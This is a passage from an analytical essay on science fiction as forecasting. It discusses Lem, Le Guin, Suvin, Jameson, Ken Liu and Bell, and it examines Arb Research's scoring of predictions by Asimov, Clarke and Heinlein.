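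The consequence Lem predicted for scientists has only partly come about. Chemists use results they can't derive, as he expected, but they still try to explain them afterwards, partly because an explanation helps them choose the next experiment.

### Machines that amplify intelligence

Lem took the idea of an intelligence amplifier from the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, who argued in 1956 that solving a problem means selecting a good answer from many possible ones. If so, a machine could select far better than the person who built it, much as a crane can lift more than its driver can.

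Lem's own contribution was to ask what would happen if nobody understood how the amplifier worked. He didn't think this would prevent people from building one. A man who jumps a ditch solves a hard problem in mechanics without being able to write down the equations, so people already rely on their brains without being able to describe how they work. A machine could be a black box in the same way, known only by what goes in and what comes out.

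Lem called government by such a machine electrocracy and considered it dangerous. Kolwas reports that Lem concluded a black box should not be the highest regulator of a society, however much information it has about inputs and outputs. People would see only its separate decisions and could not judge where they were leading.

Majewski thought this chapter had aged worst because computers had developed in a completely different direction, both technically and socially. That was a fair assessment in 2018, when most people used computers to communicate, shop and watch films. It seems less fair now that millions of people ask language models to draft, program and reason for them, and even the builders of these models can't fully explain the models' answers. Lem's social forecast has come true only to a small extent. Banks and public offices have let opaque programs influence who gets a loan or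 a benefit, but no country has handed its government to one.

### How much a forecast of the possible is worth

Like other undated predictions, claims about what is possible are safe from refutation, so the hit rate of a book full of them can only rise. Lem also thought it possible that people would one day direct the inner processes of the Sun, and a later chapter considers engineering on the scale of universes, but nobody counts these as misses. His admirers pick out virtual reality and search engines, which is hindsight selection even if each match is good.

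Lem was inconsistent about whether he was making predictions. He told an interviewer that his writings were thought models and that he did not claim they were forecasts, but in 1991 he defended one of them as a forecast that had come true. The *Summa technologiae* page on his official website, Lem.pl, likewise describes the book both as "not necessarily prophecies" and as a prophecy of today's successes in biotechnology and computing.

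Lem's quarrel with Kołakowski gives a rough idea of how hard phantomatics was to foresee. Kołakowski, a learned contemporary, read the argument in 1964 and thought it a fairy tale, so Lem was not repeating what every educated person believed. Engineers would have been less surprised. The American film-maker Morton Heilig had patented a booth with moving pictures, sound, wind and smells in 1962, and in 1965 the computer scientist Ivan Sutherland described an "ultimate display" in which a computer would control matter.

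Lem probably knew nothing of Heilig. Oramus says that Lem wrote the book almost without Western material because he could not get it. This is somewhat exaggerated, since a seminar in Kraków had obtained books from the United States and Canada, and Lem had taught himself English by working through Norbert Wiener's *Cybernetics* with a dictionary. He therefore knew about the theory but not the gadgets, so he likely reasoned his way to phantomatics.

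Foreseeing a device did not always help Lem or anyone else foresee its use. Swirski (2022), Lem's translator, gives the example of cloning, which had been a staple of futuristic fiction for decades, yet nobody predicted the South American business that clones champion ponies for rich polo players. He concludes that neither futurology nor science fiction is a good place to look for insight into the future, and he includes Lem in this. The standard is harsh, because a forecaster could understand cloning very well without thinking of polo. But breeders of valuable animals were obvious customers, and a forecaster could have predicted their interest in general terms.

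Lem made his strongest forecasts in an essay, as Wells did, and for a similar reason. Wells complained that fiction allows no open alternatives. Lem complained that a novel has to end, happily or unhappily, while history goes on. In an essay he could say that a machine was possible and list what might follow, without having to supply an ending.

### *Return from the Stars* and *Golem XIV*

Lem's early fiction was more conventional. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Lem, Stanisław*, his first novels were limited by socialist realism, the optimistic style that communist governments required. But one of them, *The Magellan Nebula* (1955), contains a central library of crystals that people consult by radio from anywhere on Earth.

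*Return from the Stars* (1961) is a better test because it shows new devices and a new society together. Its hero, the astronaut Hal Bregg, returns from a voyage that lasted ten years for him and 127 on Earth. He visits a bookshop that sells crystals instead of printed books. Customers read the crystals on an opton, a device like a book with a single page whose text changes at a touch. Most people prefer a lecton, which reads aloud in the voice and at the speed they choose. The shop keeps one master of each title and makes copies on request, so it never runs out.

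The opton closely resembles an e-reader and the lecton an audiobook, and both came within fifty years. Lem saw what copying on demand would do to publishing, since a book that nobody has to print can stay on sale forever. He was wrong about the end of print, because paper books still outsell electronic ones in most countries. Although his earlier novel had a library that worked by radio, he also didn't think of sending the text straight to the opton, so Bregg has to go to a shop for it.

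The society is a bolder invention. Doctors give every child a treatment called betrization, which makes them incapable of killing. Crime and war have disappeared, but so has the appetite for risk. People regard Bregg as a dangerous savage and have lost interest in the stars he risked his life to reach. No such treatment exists, though parents in rich countries have become more cautious about their children's safety, which is a little like the mood of the novel.

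Lem himself came to dislike this part of the book. In an autobiographical essay for *The New Yorker*, Lem (1984) called its treatment of social evil too primitive. He wrote that a drug might stop people from harming each other on purpose, but it could not remove the unintended harm that comes from their conflicting interests. This criticism is sound, because a betrized factory owner could still poison a river by accident. Lem had treated a social problem as a medical one, which is very close to what Kołakowski accused him of three years after the book appeared.

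His fiction also took a gloomier view of artificial experience than his essay did. Przekrój's *Lematrix* traces how artificial experience in his fiction moves from amusement to control. In *The Futurological Congress*, for example, drugs in the air persuade a starving and overcrowded population that it lives in luxury. Lem had asked in the essay whether a man could ever know that he had left the machine, and in the novel he adds a government that doesn't want him to know.

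*Golem XIV*, which Lem published in part in 1973 and in full in 1981, is about a machine far more intelligent than its makers. The American military builds a series of computers to plan its strategy. The fourteenth refuses, because it finds military supremacy uninteresting compared with philosophy, and the army passes it on to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. There it gives lectures until it eventually stops speaking. In them, it says that evolution's designs get worse as they become more complicated, and that human reason is an organ that makes up for a poorly built animal.

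The best idea in the book is that Golem's owners lose control of it because it outgrows the purpose they gave it, not because it rebels or wants to rule anybody. But Lem hardly describes any social consequences, and he doesn't consider what would happen if every office had such a machine. Like Captain Nemo's submarine, Golem is almost the only one of its kind, and a small circle of scholars visits it while the world outside carries on much as before.

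### Lem against science fiction

Lem thought other writers did much worse. *Fantastyka i futurologia* (1970), his study of science fiction, covers more than 400 of them and concludes that the genre had become a vulgar mythology of technological civilisation. Its writers were free to imagine conditions of life that had never existed and to ask what people would think, want and believe under them. Lem complained that most writers used this freedom to retell fairy tales, crime stories and adventures.

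Lem tried to explain why in his essay "Science Fiction: A Hopeless Case, with Exceptions", reprinted in *Microworlds* (Lem, 1984). Science fiction's defenders, he argued, wanted the respect due to serious thought about the fate of humanity, but answered serious criticism by saying the genre was only entertainment. Publishers paid for quantity, and fans praised good and bad books alike, so a writer gained little by thinking harder. The main exception was the American novelist Philip K. Dick, who in Lem's opinion had made something original out of the genre's usual trash. Remarks like these infuriated the Science Fiction Writers of America.

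*Summa Technologiae* makes a similar complaint about stories of space travel, whose "ships" have helmsmen and officers of the watch and whose thirtieth-century pirates come from old historical novels. *In context* (2017) quotes Lem's objection to "serving up the present larded with startling improvements" and applies it to Pohl and Clarke, whose futures it describes as the 1950s or 1960s going on forever. This is the same complaint Russ makes about the suburb in space, but it covers almost everything rather than just the family.

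The charge is hard to check because Lem was not a neutral reader. He had little access to Western science fiction until the mid-1960s, then read a great deal of it quickly and compared it with his own ambitions. Pohl is also an odd target, since in "The Midas Plague" he does ask how people would live under conditions that had never existed, even if his answer is silly. But Lem's explanation is plausible, because writers will supply familiar plots if the market pays for them, whether or not they can foresee anything.

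Lem also shared the blind spot about women that Russ had found in the writers he despised. Zylinska notes that he considered women an "unnecessary complication" in literature and scholarship, and his scientists, pilots and philosophers are nearly all men. In *Return from the Stars* he changed reading, money, crime and courage, but Bregg still falls in love with another man's wife, carries her off and marries her.

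## The case that science fiction describes the present

Lem complained that other writers passed off the present as the future. Many writers, and most critics who study them, reply that the present is the proper subject of science fiction. If this is right, it makes little sense to ask whether science fiction writers predict machines or social change, because they aren't trying to predict either.

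### Le Guin's thought experiment

The best-known statement of this view comes from the American novelist Ursula K. Le Guin. Her novel *The Left Hand of Darkness* (1969) describes a planet whose people have no fixed sex. They are neither male nor female for most of each month, then become one or the other for a few days, and any of them can bear a child. In an introduction to the novel first published in 1976, Le Guin wrote that "at certain odd times of day in certain weathers, we already are" androgynous, and denied that she was predicting or recommending androgyny.

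In her introduction to *The Left Hand of Darkness*, Ursula K. Le Guin wrote, "Science fiction is not predictive; it is descriptive." She suggested reading the novel and other science fiction as thought experiments. A writer supposes, for example, that a young doctor has made a human being or that the Allies lost the Second World War, and sees what happens. She said that physicists such as Erwin Schrödinger used thought experiments to describe reality, not to predict the future.

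But some thought experiments in physics do predict. Galileo imagined tying a light stone to a heavy one. If heavy stones fell faster, the light stone would slow the heavy one down, yet the pair would also fall faster than the heavy stone alone because it weighs more. Both can't be true, so the stones must fall at the same speed, and anyone can check this by dropping them. Fiction is much looser, but a story that begins "let's say" also implies how people would behave if something happened. Nobody will ever be able to test what Le Guin implied about her androgynes, but Forster's "The Machine Stops" became testable once people had video calls.

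Le Guin also disliked extrapolation, which she compared to feeding mice huge doses of a food additive to find out what small doses do to people. The mice nearly always get cancer, and extrapolated futures nearly always end in the loss of liberty or the end of life on Earth. The comparison supports extrapolation more than she intended. If an additive gives cancer to one animal in 10,000 at the normal dose, a test on 50 mice at that dose has only about a 0.5% chance of finding any cases. A large dose shows what kind of harm to look for, and the toxicologist then has to estimate how much smaller the risk is at the normal dose. Similarly, Keller's motorists who have lost the use of their legs show a real effect of driving everywhere, but greatly exaggerate its size.

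Le Guin told readers who wanted to know about next Tuesday to ask the weather bureau, because novelists can only say what the weather is now. Forecasters also start with the current weather, measuring pressure, temperature and wind in thousands of places and then calculating what happens next. Small errors in their description of the current weather grow, so the forecasts become useless after about two weeks.

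A novelist's description of society is vague, but it can still help a reader foresee social change. If men and women in 1969 were less different than their customs assumed, as Le Guin's *The Left Hand of Darkness* suggests, a reader could expect women to move into men's jobs once employers let them. Le Guin didn't draw that conclusion, and many feminists had already reached it without the help of science fiction.

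### Suvin and the pregnant king

In *Estrangement and Cognition*, the critic Darko Suvin (1979) turned a similar view into a definition of science fiction as the literature of "cognitive estrangement." He credits Lem's study of the genre with emboldening him. Estrangement means making a familiar thing look odd so that people notice it. "Cognitive" means that readers can reason about the odd world because it obeys laws, as the real one does. The definition excludes realistic novels, which lack estrangement, and fairy tales, which do not explain how a carpet could fly.

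In *The Left Hand of Darkness*, the narrator mentions in passing that the king is pregnant. A reader who finds this absurd may ask why they assumed that a ruler would be a man, and what else they assume about rulers. Suvin calls the new thing that prompts such questions the novum. In this novel, it is the androgynous people.

Suvin considers technological prediction a lower stage of the genre. He says *From the Earth to the Moon* adds only "one easily digestible new technological variable" to the old world, and the excitement soon wears off. He is judging literary quality, though, and a dull book can still contain a good forecast. Canavan (2016) says in *The "Suvin Event"* that Suvin's definition of the genre is now everywhere in scholarly introductions to the field, and that even his opponents have spent four decades reacting to it.

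Suvin took the idea of estrangement from the German playwright Bertolt Brecht, whose own example undermines the contrast between estrangement and prediction. Brecht wanted audiences to look at ordinary life as Galileo looked at a swinging chandelier, with such surprise that he went on to find the rules behind its motion. One of those rules was that a wide swing takes about as long as a narrow one. The rule described the chandelier in front of Galileo, but it also let him predict how the next one would swing, and within a few decades the Dutch scientist Christiaan Huygens had used a pendulum to regulate a clock. Estrangement therefore helps with prediction when it leads to a rule, but not when it leads only to surprise.

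Suvin's theory didn't require science fiction to predict anything, but he relied on a prediction himself when he wrote the essay. In a 2014 postscript, he admitted he had assumed that history was moving towards socialism, with some setbacks. "I was wrong," he wrote. The assumption had let him concentrate on literary form without worrying about history.

### Jameson's unimaginable future

The American Marxist critic Fredric Jameson went further than Le Guin. His essay *Progress Versus Utopia; or, Can We Imagine the Future?* (1982) begins with Walter Scott's historical novels. The Hungarian critic Georg Lukács had argued that these novels expressed a new sense of the past as a different kind of society, out of which the present had grown. Jameson argues that this sense was fading from the historical novel by the time of Verne's first books, and that science fiction took over by treating the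 present as the past of an imagined future.

Fredric Jameson argues that people can't see their own society as a whole because it is too large and they are too used to it. Science fiction, he says, turns "our own present into the determinate past of something yet to come". After reading a story set in the year 3000, for example, a reader can see a supermarket as a future ruin. The effect doesn't depend on whether the imagined future is pleasant or horrible, or on whether it ever arrives.

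Jameson's other, more pessimistic claim is that writers who try to describe a truly different society fall back on the one they know, so their books demonstrate "our incapacity to imagine the future". He thinks this happens because the social system people live under limits everyone's imagination, not because writers lack talent. *Jumpstarting the Future with Fredric Jameson* expresses the same worry that it has become almost impossible to imagine a future that is neither a continuation of the present nor its destruction.

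One of Jameson's examples is *Andromeda*, a Soviet novel by Ivan Yefremov about a peaceful, classless world. An exhausted administrator recovers through physical work at a lonely ocean laboratory. His successor, whose reckless experiment has killed people, goes to an "island of oblivion" where offenders live apart. Jameson concludes that Yefremov tried to imagine a world without conflict and ended up bringing back the asylum and the prison. That reading is clever, but Yefremov may simply have been sensible to provide for depressed and reckless people, since any large society will probably have some of both.

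Jameson's criticism of Orwell is weaker. He thinks the state in *Nineteen Eighty-Four* couldn't have total technological control while science decayed for lack of freedom. But a government can keep using telescreens without inventing anything new. It can also fund the few kinds of research it wants, as the Soviet Union did when it built spacecraft while its shops ran short of ordinary goods.

Jameson's theory is also hard to test. He admires several utopias of the 1970s, including Le Guin's *The Dispossessed* and Russ's *The Female Man*, which look like evidence that writers can imagine a different society. But he says a utopia's deepest purpose is to show that nobody can imagine one. If an impressive utopia and a feeble one both support the theory, no novel could count against it. A more modest claim, that most writers imagine societies more like their own than they realise, is easy to test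 and has plenty of support.

### An accusation and an excuse

Jameson and Le Guin both deny that science fiction shows the future, but for different reasons. They would therefore judge Russ's suburb in space differently. Jameson would expect a writer imagining the year 100,000 to reproduce his own neighborhood, and his argument extends Russ's charge from the family to the whole social order. Le Guin's argument would excuse the writer, because a novelist who never meant to predict the future of the family hasn't failed at it.

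However, the excuse fails by Le Guin's own standard. She wanted fiction to describe the present truthfully, but most of the suburban marriages that Russ complained about don't describe anything, because the writers included them without thinking. A galactic empire full of housewives makes sex roles look permanent, rather than making readers notice them as *The Left Hand of Darkness* does.

Jameson's position also has a difficulty. He says that typical science fiction "does not seriously attempt to imagine" the real future of society, and also that it shows people can't imagine that future. But writers who don't try to imagine the future can't show that it is impossible to do so. The evidence for Jameson's claim has to come from writers who were really trying, such as Wells in his essays. Wells was wrong about women's work but right about the suburb, which suggests that his imagination was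 limited but not confined to the present.

### Ken Liu and the cars of 1900

The American writer Ken Liu agrees with Le Guin but gives a different reason. *Why Science Fiction Can't Predict the Future* (Liu, 2026) starts with pictures French artists made in 1899 of life in 2000. In them, firemen fly on bat wings, a machine turns eggs into chickens ready to eat, and another machine cleans the floor while a woman stands by and controls it through a cable. Liu, who often has to rescue his own robot vacuum cleaner, thinks this last picture got something right. In his view, the artists understood what people worried about but chose the wrong solutions.

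An artist needed little foresight to draw wishes that people would still have in 2000, because people in almost any century want more food, faster travel and less housework.

Liu's argument about chance is better. He reports that in about 1900, 40% of American cars ran on steam, 38% on electricity and 22% on petrol. A sensible observer would have bet on steam or electricity. Mechanics knew steam well, although the boiler could take half an hour to heat up. Electric cars started instantly and held some of the early speed records. Petrol cars were loud, stalled easily and could injure the person cranking the engine.

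Historians have attributed petrol's success to cheap Texan oil, the electric starter, Henry Ford, and the collapse of a company that rented out electric cars. Each explanation is plausible, but once petrol was ahead, it attracted the money and the engineers, so it improved faster than its rivals. Liu says that people then mistake the results of a technology's success for its causes. Science fiction writers have to pick the winning technology before any of this has happened, and then make its success look inevitable.

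This shows only that nobody could have been confident about which engine would win, whereas Liu claims that science fiction can *never* predict the future. A forecaster in 1900 could have made a reasonable forecast by treating the market shares as rough odds and giving petrol a 22% chance, even though petrol won.

Many of the car's effects on society hardly depended on its type of engine. A steam car takes up as much room at the kerb as a petrol car, and Wells's argument for the motor suburb depended only on fast, cheap travel. Some effects, such as smog and the political importance of oil, did depend on petrol. But in this case the machine was harder to predict than many of those effects, which is the reverse of the usual complaint about science fiction.

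Liu is more persuasive about Orwell. Liu says that people who call Orwell prescient are really praising a powerful metaphor. They point to the cameras and recording devices that are now everywhere, but the watchers are mostly companies, advertisers and other members of the public, and people gave up much of their privacy voluntarily for convenience. "Big Brother" gives people a way to talk about surveillance, even when it misleads them about who is watching.

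### Bell's agenda of questions

The sociological reply is that science fiction can look ahead without predicting particular events. *Daniel Bell, Social Forecasting, and Science Fiction* (Seeger and Davison-Vecchione, 2023) takes this idea from Daniel Bell, the American sociologist who wrote *The Coming of Post-Industrial Society* (1973). Bell used "prediction" only for single events, such as who will win an election, which depend on too many forces meeting at one moment. He used "forecasting" for slow changes in how a society works, such as the move from farms to factories, which are hard to reverse once begun. Such a forecast gives a society an "agenda of questions" that it will have to answer.

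In 1987, for example, Bell wrote about the United States in 2013. He said networks carrying data instantly over thousands of miles would break up old habits about where people do things. He didn't foresee Google or Zoom, but a reader could have used the forecast to ask who would still need an office.

Seeger and Davison-Vecchione argue that novels can do the same. In Cory Doctorow's *Walkaway* (2017), people use 3D printers to make what they need and leave the capitalist economy. They say the novel doesn't have to be right about the people who walk away, because its value lies in exploring what would happen if anyone could make almost anything. Bell mostly ignored science fiction. He thought it dealt with technology, and he mentioned Clarke only as a technological forecaster.

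They also think that Bell underrated how forecasts affect readers. The hero of Bellamy's *Looking Backward* spends most of the book in the socialist Boston of 2000, then dreams that he is back in the 1880s and is horrified by poverty he used to ignore. Estrangement and forecasting worked together, since the imagined Boston made the real one look strange. The novel inspired hundreds of political clubs, but the United States never adopted Bellamy's economy, so a book can change politics without its forecast coming true.

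An agenda of questions can hardly fail. Seeger and Davison-Vecchione judge forecasts by whether they are plausible, but many plausible things never happen. A fairer test would also count the questions that governments and families later had to face but no novel had raised, rather than only picking out *Walkaway* or *Looking Backward* in hindsight.

Some professional planners care even less about accuracy. Mechanical Dolphin's *It's not about tomorrow, 1* (2021), a post on scenario planning, draws on Le Guin and recommends choosing imagined futures for how usefully they challenge people's view of the present. This is good advice for a group that agrees too easily, but anyone who then has to spend money also needs at least a rough idea of which futures are likely.

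### Does it matter what the author meant?

Le Guin was entitled to say what she meant by her own novel, but her claim fits the whole genre less well, because some writers did mean to forecast. Wells called *Anticipations* a "sincerely intended forecast", and Clarke was making a serious technical proposal when he described communications satellites. Both examples are non-fiction, which partly supports her. Wells complained that earlier forecasts had nearly always been written as fiction, and that their writers had usually given in to the temptation to write satire. Yet he went on putting forecasts with dates into his novels, and Campbell asked his writers for prophecy, so forecasting and storytelling were never as separate as Le Guin claimed.

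An author's intention doesn't decide whether a statement comes true. Wells's serious prediction about submarines was wrong. In *Gulliver's Travels* (1726), Jonathan Swift gave Mars two moons as part of a joke about astronomers, and in 1877 an American astronomer discovered that it has exactly two. Swift deserves little credit for foresight, because he was probably borrowing an old guess by Johannes Kepler, who thought Mars ought to have two moons since the Earth had one and Jupiter seemed to have four.

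The author's intention matters more when critics assign blame. They can fairly fault Wells for misjudging the submarine because he was trying to predict the future, but it would be unfair to fault Le Guin because nobody has become androgynous. Readers can still check what a book got right, whatever its author intended.

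## What systematic scoring of writers' predictions shows

In 2022 Arb Research, a small consultancy, carried out the most thorough check so far on science fiction writers as forecasters. It scored several hundred predictions that Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein had made outside their fiction, in essays, interviews and factual books, where they were mostly speaking for themselves.

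Holden Karnofsky commissioned the study while he was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker. The economist Tyler Cowen had asked how well past thinkers predicted the future, and had warned against looking only at those who became famous for being right. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky explains that he therefore wanted people known for something other than accurate predictions. He vaguely remembered that science fiction had a "Big Three", searched online and used the names he found. He glanced at a few of their predictions to see whether they were relevant, but says he didn't try out other writers first.

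Arb collected 475 files, about a third of the three men's non-fiction, and went through them with text searches and by hand. This avoids most of the hindsight selection that makes lists of famous hits unreliable. But Arb dropped any prediction that had no bearing on technology. The study could include social effects of technology, such as traffic jams, but a forecast that people would stop marrying would have counted only if it involved technology. The study therefore leaves out much of what Russ wanted writers to think about.

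Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, sums up the result by saying that the writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

### Right, wrong and how hard

Arb gave each prediction 2 points if it was clearly right, 1 if it was ambiguous or a near miss, and 0 if it was clearly wrong. It also rated how hard each prediction was to make. The examples below come from Clarke's predictions.

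| Difficulty | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Already generally known | Rich people will get better healthcare than poor people |
| 2 | Expert consensus | Nearly every American home will have a video player |
| 3 | Speculative but on trend | Email |
| 4 | Above trend, or oddly detailed | Insulin pumps implanted under the skin |
| 5 | Prescient, with no trend to go on | (very rare) |

Arb's study includes a difficulty rating, which Crabtree's percentages for Wells and Altshuller's tallies for Verne lacked. Level 5 of that rating is the closest the study comes to qualitative change, much like the top of the novelty scale. But a note in Arb's data sheet for Clarke mentions only three predictions at that level, so the study mostly tests how well writers followed trends.

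Most of the predictions had no date. Arb usually gave these a deadline based on the average time span of the same author's dated predictions, which for Clarke was about 37 years. In *Profiles of the Future*, for example, Clarke wrote, without giving a date, that surgeons would operate "a world away from their patients". Arb dated the prediction to 1960, gave it until 1997 and marked it wrong. In 2001 surgeons in New York removed the gall bladder of a patient in Strasbourg. Such operations are still rare, so a strict judge might have marked the prediction wrong even without Arb's deadline.

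### The three records

The table shows how many predictions looking at least 30 years ahead were right and how many were wrong. The percentages leave out ambiguous cases and near misses. Karnofsky gives the figures for all predictions, technology predictions and difficult predictions (levels 4 and 5). The remaining column is the total minus the technology predictions.

| Writer | All | Technology alone | Technology with economy or culture | Difficult |
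|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 right, 29 wrong (44%) | 11 right, 4 wrong (73%) | 12 right, 25 wrong (32%) | 10 right, 11 wrong (48%) |
| Clarke | 129 right, 148 wrong (47%) | 85 right, 82 wrong (51%) | 44 right, 66 wrong (40%) | 14 right, 10 wrong (58%) |
| Heinlein | 19 right, 41 wrong (32%) | 14 right, 20 wrong (41%) | 5 right, 21 wrong (19%) | 1 right, 16 wrong (6%) |

Asimov's 73% excludes eight technology predictions that were ambiguous or near misses. Counting those as failures lowers his score to 48%, compared with 43% for Clarke and 35% for Heinlein.

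Asimov and Clarke had hit rates of 42% and 45% on the easier predictions and did better on the difficult ones, which should fail more often. There were so few difficult predictions that this may be chance. But the scorers also knew what had happened, and an odd detail probably looks more remarkable once it has come true, while the same detail in a failed prediction may just look silly. If so, hindsight somewhat biased the difficulty ratings.

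### Asimov's visit to 2014

Asimov's best-known predictions come from a 1964 newspaper article in which he imagined the World's Fair of 2014. He wrote that people would use the screen of a telephone "for studying documents and photographs and reading passages from books". Karnofsky thinks this prediction would have been impressive even in 2004. Asimov also expected that only uncrewed ships would have landed on Mars by 2014, with a crewed expedition "in the works". Arb counted that as correct too, though in 2014 NASA aimed to send people to Mars in the 2030s but had no funded expedition.

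He wrongly predicted that transport would increasingly travel through the air "a foot or two off the ground". He also expected a 2014 World's Fair, which was never held, where visitors could watch ballet from every side on a life-size television shaped like a slowly turning cube.

The mistake about hovering vehicles was common at the time. Lem made it in the same year, and Clarke had already written that hovercraft might have a revolutionary effect on trade, international politics and even where people lived. The first full-size hovercraft had crossed the English Channel in 1959, and all three men seem to have extrapolated from it. Clarke's later book *July 20, 2019* (1986) was more cautious than his earlier forecast. It says that hovercraft would not replace ordinary ships by 2019, which Arb scored as a correct prediction.

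Asimov's predictions about daily life were less accurate. Open Culture (2013) quotes his predictions that mankind would "suffer badly from the disease of boredom" and that psychiatry would be by far the most important branch of medicine in 2014. He thought "work" would be the most glorious word in the language in a "society of enforced leisure". He also expected all high-school students to become proficient in binary arithmetic and to learn computer languages "to perfection".

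Vice objects that no such society of leisure exists. It suggests that Asimov extrapolated from the fairly generous social programmes of the 1960s and so assumed that people whose jobs disappeared would still be looked after. According to Scientific American, technology would fill any extra leisure it created, for instance with streaming films.

Both objections are reasonable, but Asimov's forecast failed at an earlier step, because machines had not taken over most routine work by 2014 as he expected. It is therefore still unknown whether a population with nothing to do would be bored, or whether films would be enough. Predictions of social consequences are generally hard to score for this reason. If the machine is late, the predicted consequence counts as wrong even if the reasoning that connects them was good.

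His population forecast was more accurate. He expected 350 million Americans, roughly 10% more than the actual figure of about 317 million. This was a quantitative change, and demographers already published estimates he could have used.

### Clarke, Heinlein and the common cold

Many of Clarke's correct predictions were cautious. In 1950 he called it fairly certain that the first spacecraft to inspect the planets would orbit them without trying to land, and might carry television equipment instead of people. Karnofsky found predictions like this less impressive than Asimov's because they often amount to saying that progress won't be very exciting. He much preferred Clarke's 1964 prediction that, perhaps within fifty years, satellites would let people contact friends anywhere on Earth without knowing where they were. Clarke said a man could then do business from Tahiti as well as from London.

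Clarke wrongly predicted that huge factories would use fusion power to extract metals from seawater, perhaps before 2000. In 1949 he also expected "robot explorers dotted all over Mars" by about 1983. By then the United States had landed two working robots there, but neither could move around.

Heinlein got only one of his 17 clearly resolved difficult predictions right. Some of his successes were predictions that probably impossible things, such as time travel, would not happen. He also seems to have predicted both outcomes for the common cold. Karnofsky was pleased to read his prediction that people would probably still be looking for a cure, but then found that Heinlein had written elsewhere that "cancer, the common cold, and tooth decay will all be conquered".

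Heinlein may deserve slightly more credit than he got. In 1949 he wrote that interplanetary travel was waiting at the front door, "C.O.D. It's yours when you pay for it." Arb's scorers read this as a prediction of commercial flights between planets, which would make it wrong. But "C.O.D." means cash on delivery, so he may have meant only that engineers could do it if somebody paid. On that reading he was arguably right, since the Apollo programme showed how much a government could achieve when it was willing to pay.

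Judges also disagree about which predictions were obvious. The commentator at Black Gate thought Heinlein's prediction that mankind would not destroy itself was a safe one. Karnofsky counts it among Heinlein's decent ones because he guesses that many people at the time expected the opposite.

### Machines against the uses of machines

Arb's three labels roughly separate predictions about machines from predictions about society. "Tech" covers what technology can do, "Tech × econ" covers technology and the economy, and "Tech × culture" covers technology and culture. The three writers' combined hit rate was 51% for technology alone and 35% for the other two labels together. Each writer did better on technology alone, and the gap was largest for Asimov, even though he had told other writers that the important prediction was the parking problem.

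This supports the view that machines are easier to foresee, but the scorers seem to have held predictions about machines to a lower standard. The 1986 book predicts that robots will fight crime and do heavy construction by 2019. Arb marked both predictions correct, citing news stories about Dallas police killing a suspect with a bomb robot and a Japanese company testing robots on a dam. Remote surgery, which Arb labelled "Tech × econ", also existed by the time of scoring, but the scorer marked that prediction wrong with the comment "Rare and dodgy".

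The first two cases needed only a single working machine to count, while the third needed surgeons to be using it routinely. If the scorers often applied different standards like these, part of the gap between 51% and 35% reflects how long people take to adopt things.

This report's own count covers the first 201 rows of Arb's alphabetical sheet of Clarke's predictions, ending at "Moon base". It includes a few predictions for less than 30 years ahead.

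| Label | Right | Partly right | Wrong | Share fully right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tech | 44 | 24 | 46 | 39% |
| Tech × econ | 18 | 7 | 22 | 38% |
| Tech × culture | 15 | 3 | 22 | 38% |

The three shares are almost identical, and the average difficulty for each label is between 2.3 and 2.5. Without the partly right predictions, the shares differ slightly more, at 49%, 45% and 41%. These rows cover only part of one writer's record, so they don't support a firm conclusion. Clarke's full totals show a wider gap, so technology predictions must do better relative to the others in the later rows than in these.

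The 201 rows are also less independent than they look, because about two thirds of them come from one book, *July 20, 2019*, including 37 of the 40 labelled "Tech × culture". The figures are therefore almost no help in judging how well Clarke, writing in the 1950s or 1960s, foresaw social change.

Predictions labeled "Culture" aren't always about society either. Eight of the 22 wrong ones are about sport. One is that Kevlar and boron will replace graphite in tennis racquets, which is about materials. Another is that football helmets will be attached to the rest of the uniform. Meanwhile, Arb used the "Tech" label for predictions that clerical jobs would be lost to computers and that fewer civilians would die in war.

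Some of the rows do describe social consequences. Clarke's book correctly predicted that students would take classes by video from home and send their essays to professors electronically, and that part-time novelists would publish their own books. It wrongly predicted that population growth would almost stop by the 1990s. It also predicted bookshops that keep no printed stock and print each book on demand, much like the shop in Lem's *Return from the Stars*. Arb marked this prediction wrong. On-demand printing is common, but readers order the books online instead of going to a shop.

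### Computers did better than spaceships

Across the same 201 rows, Clarke's accuracy varies much more by subject than by label. He was fully right in 15 of the 17 rows that Arb filed under information technology, and right in eight of the 27 about spacecraft, satellites, the Moon, Mars and other space topics.

Seven of the computing predictions were about how people would use the technology, such as distance learning, electronic books and video calls abroad, and he got six right. So in this field he foresaw uses about as well as devices. Ten of the 17 were easier than they sound, because they date from 1986, when personal computers and email already existed. But in 1974 he had described a home computer terminal for bank statements and theatre bookings, and in 1976 he had described email.

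Clarke's speciality was space, and he had led the British Interplanetary Society. Three of his four predictions about rocket engineering in these rows were right. In 1950 he wrote that rocket exhausts might eventually reach 4 to 4.5 kilometres per second, as they do in engines that burn hydrogen and oxygen. He also foresaw the ion rocket, which gets its thrust from electrically accelerated particles. But he expected a permanent Moon base by 2000, giant space stations by 2001, and people on Mars by 2010 with luck.

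The likely reason is cost. Computers became cheaper for decades, so millions of people could find uses for them, as had happened with the car. Sending people into space stayed so expensive that it depended on a few governments. Clarke knew far less about budgets than about rockets. In a 1982 foreword, he blamed the Vietnam War, saying that the money spent on it would have paid for everything in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

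### Who gets to look impressive

Arb also gave each prediction a score for how impressive it was. The numbers in the sheet fit a simple formula:

score = (points ÷ 2) × (difficulty ÷ 5) × log₁₀(years ahead) × weight

The weight is 1 for "Tech", 0.66 for "Tech × econ" and 0.33 for "Tech × culture". Clarke's book correctly predicted both computerised hospital records and a boom in self-published books 33 years ahead, each with a difficulty of 3. The hospital records prediction, labelled "Tech", scores 1 × 0.6 × 1.52 × 1, or 0.91, and Arb classed it as very impressive. The self-publishing prediction, labelled "Tech × culture", scores a third as much, 0.30, and didn't count as impressive. Even at difficulty 4, a culture prediction would score only 0.40, which is still too low.

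The weights made sense for Karnofsky, who wanted to know how well people foresee new technology such as advanced AI. But Arb didn't apply them to failed predictions. It measured embarrassment as the average of 1 ÷ difficulty and 1 ÷ log₁₀(years ahead), so failed predictions that were easy and short-range score highest. The failed football uniform prediction, which is about culture, gets the same embarrassment score as a failed prediction of dent-proof plastic car wings. Ratios of impressive hits to embarrassing misses are therefore a poor measure of social foresight, because a writer who made only social predictions could have many embarrassing misses and almost no impressive hits, however good their judgement was.

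### What the scorers accepted

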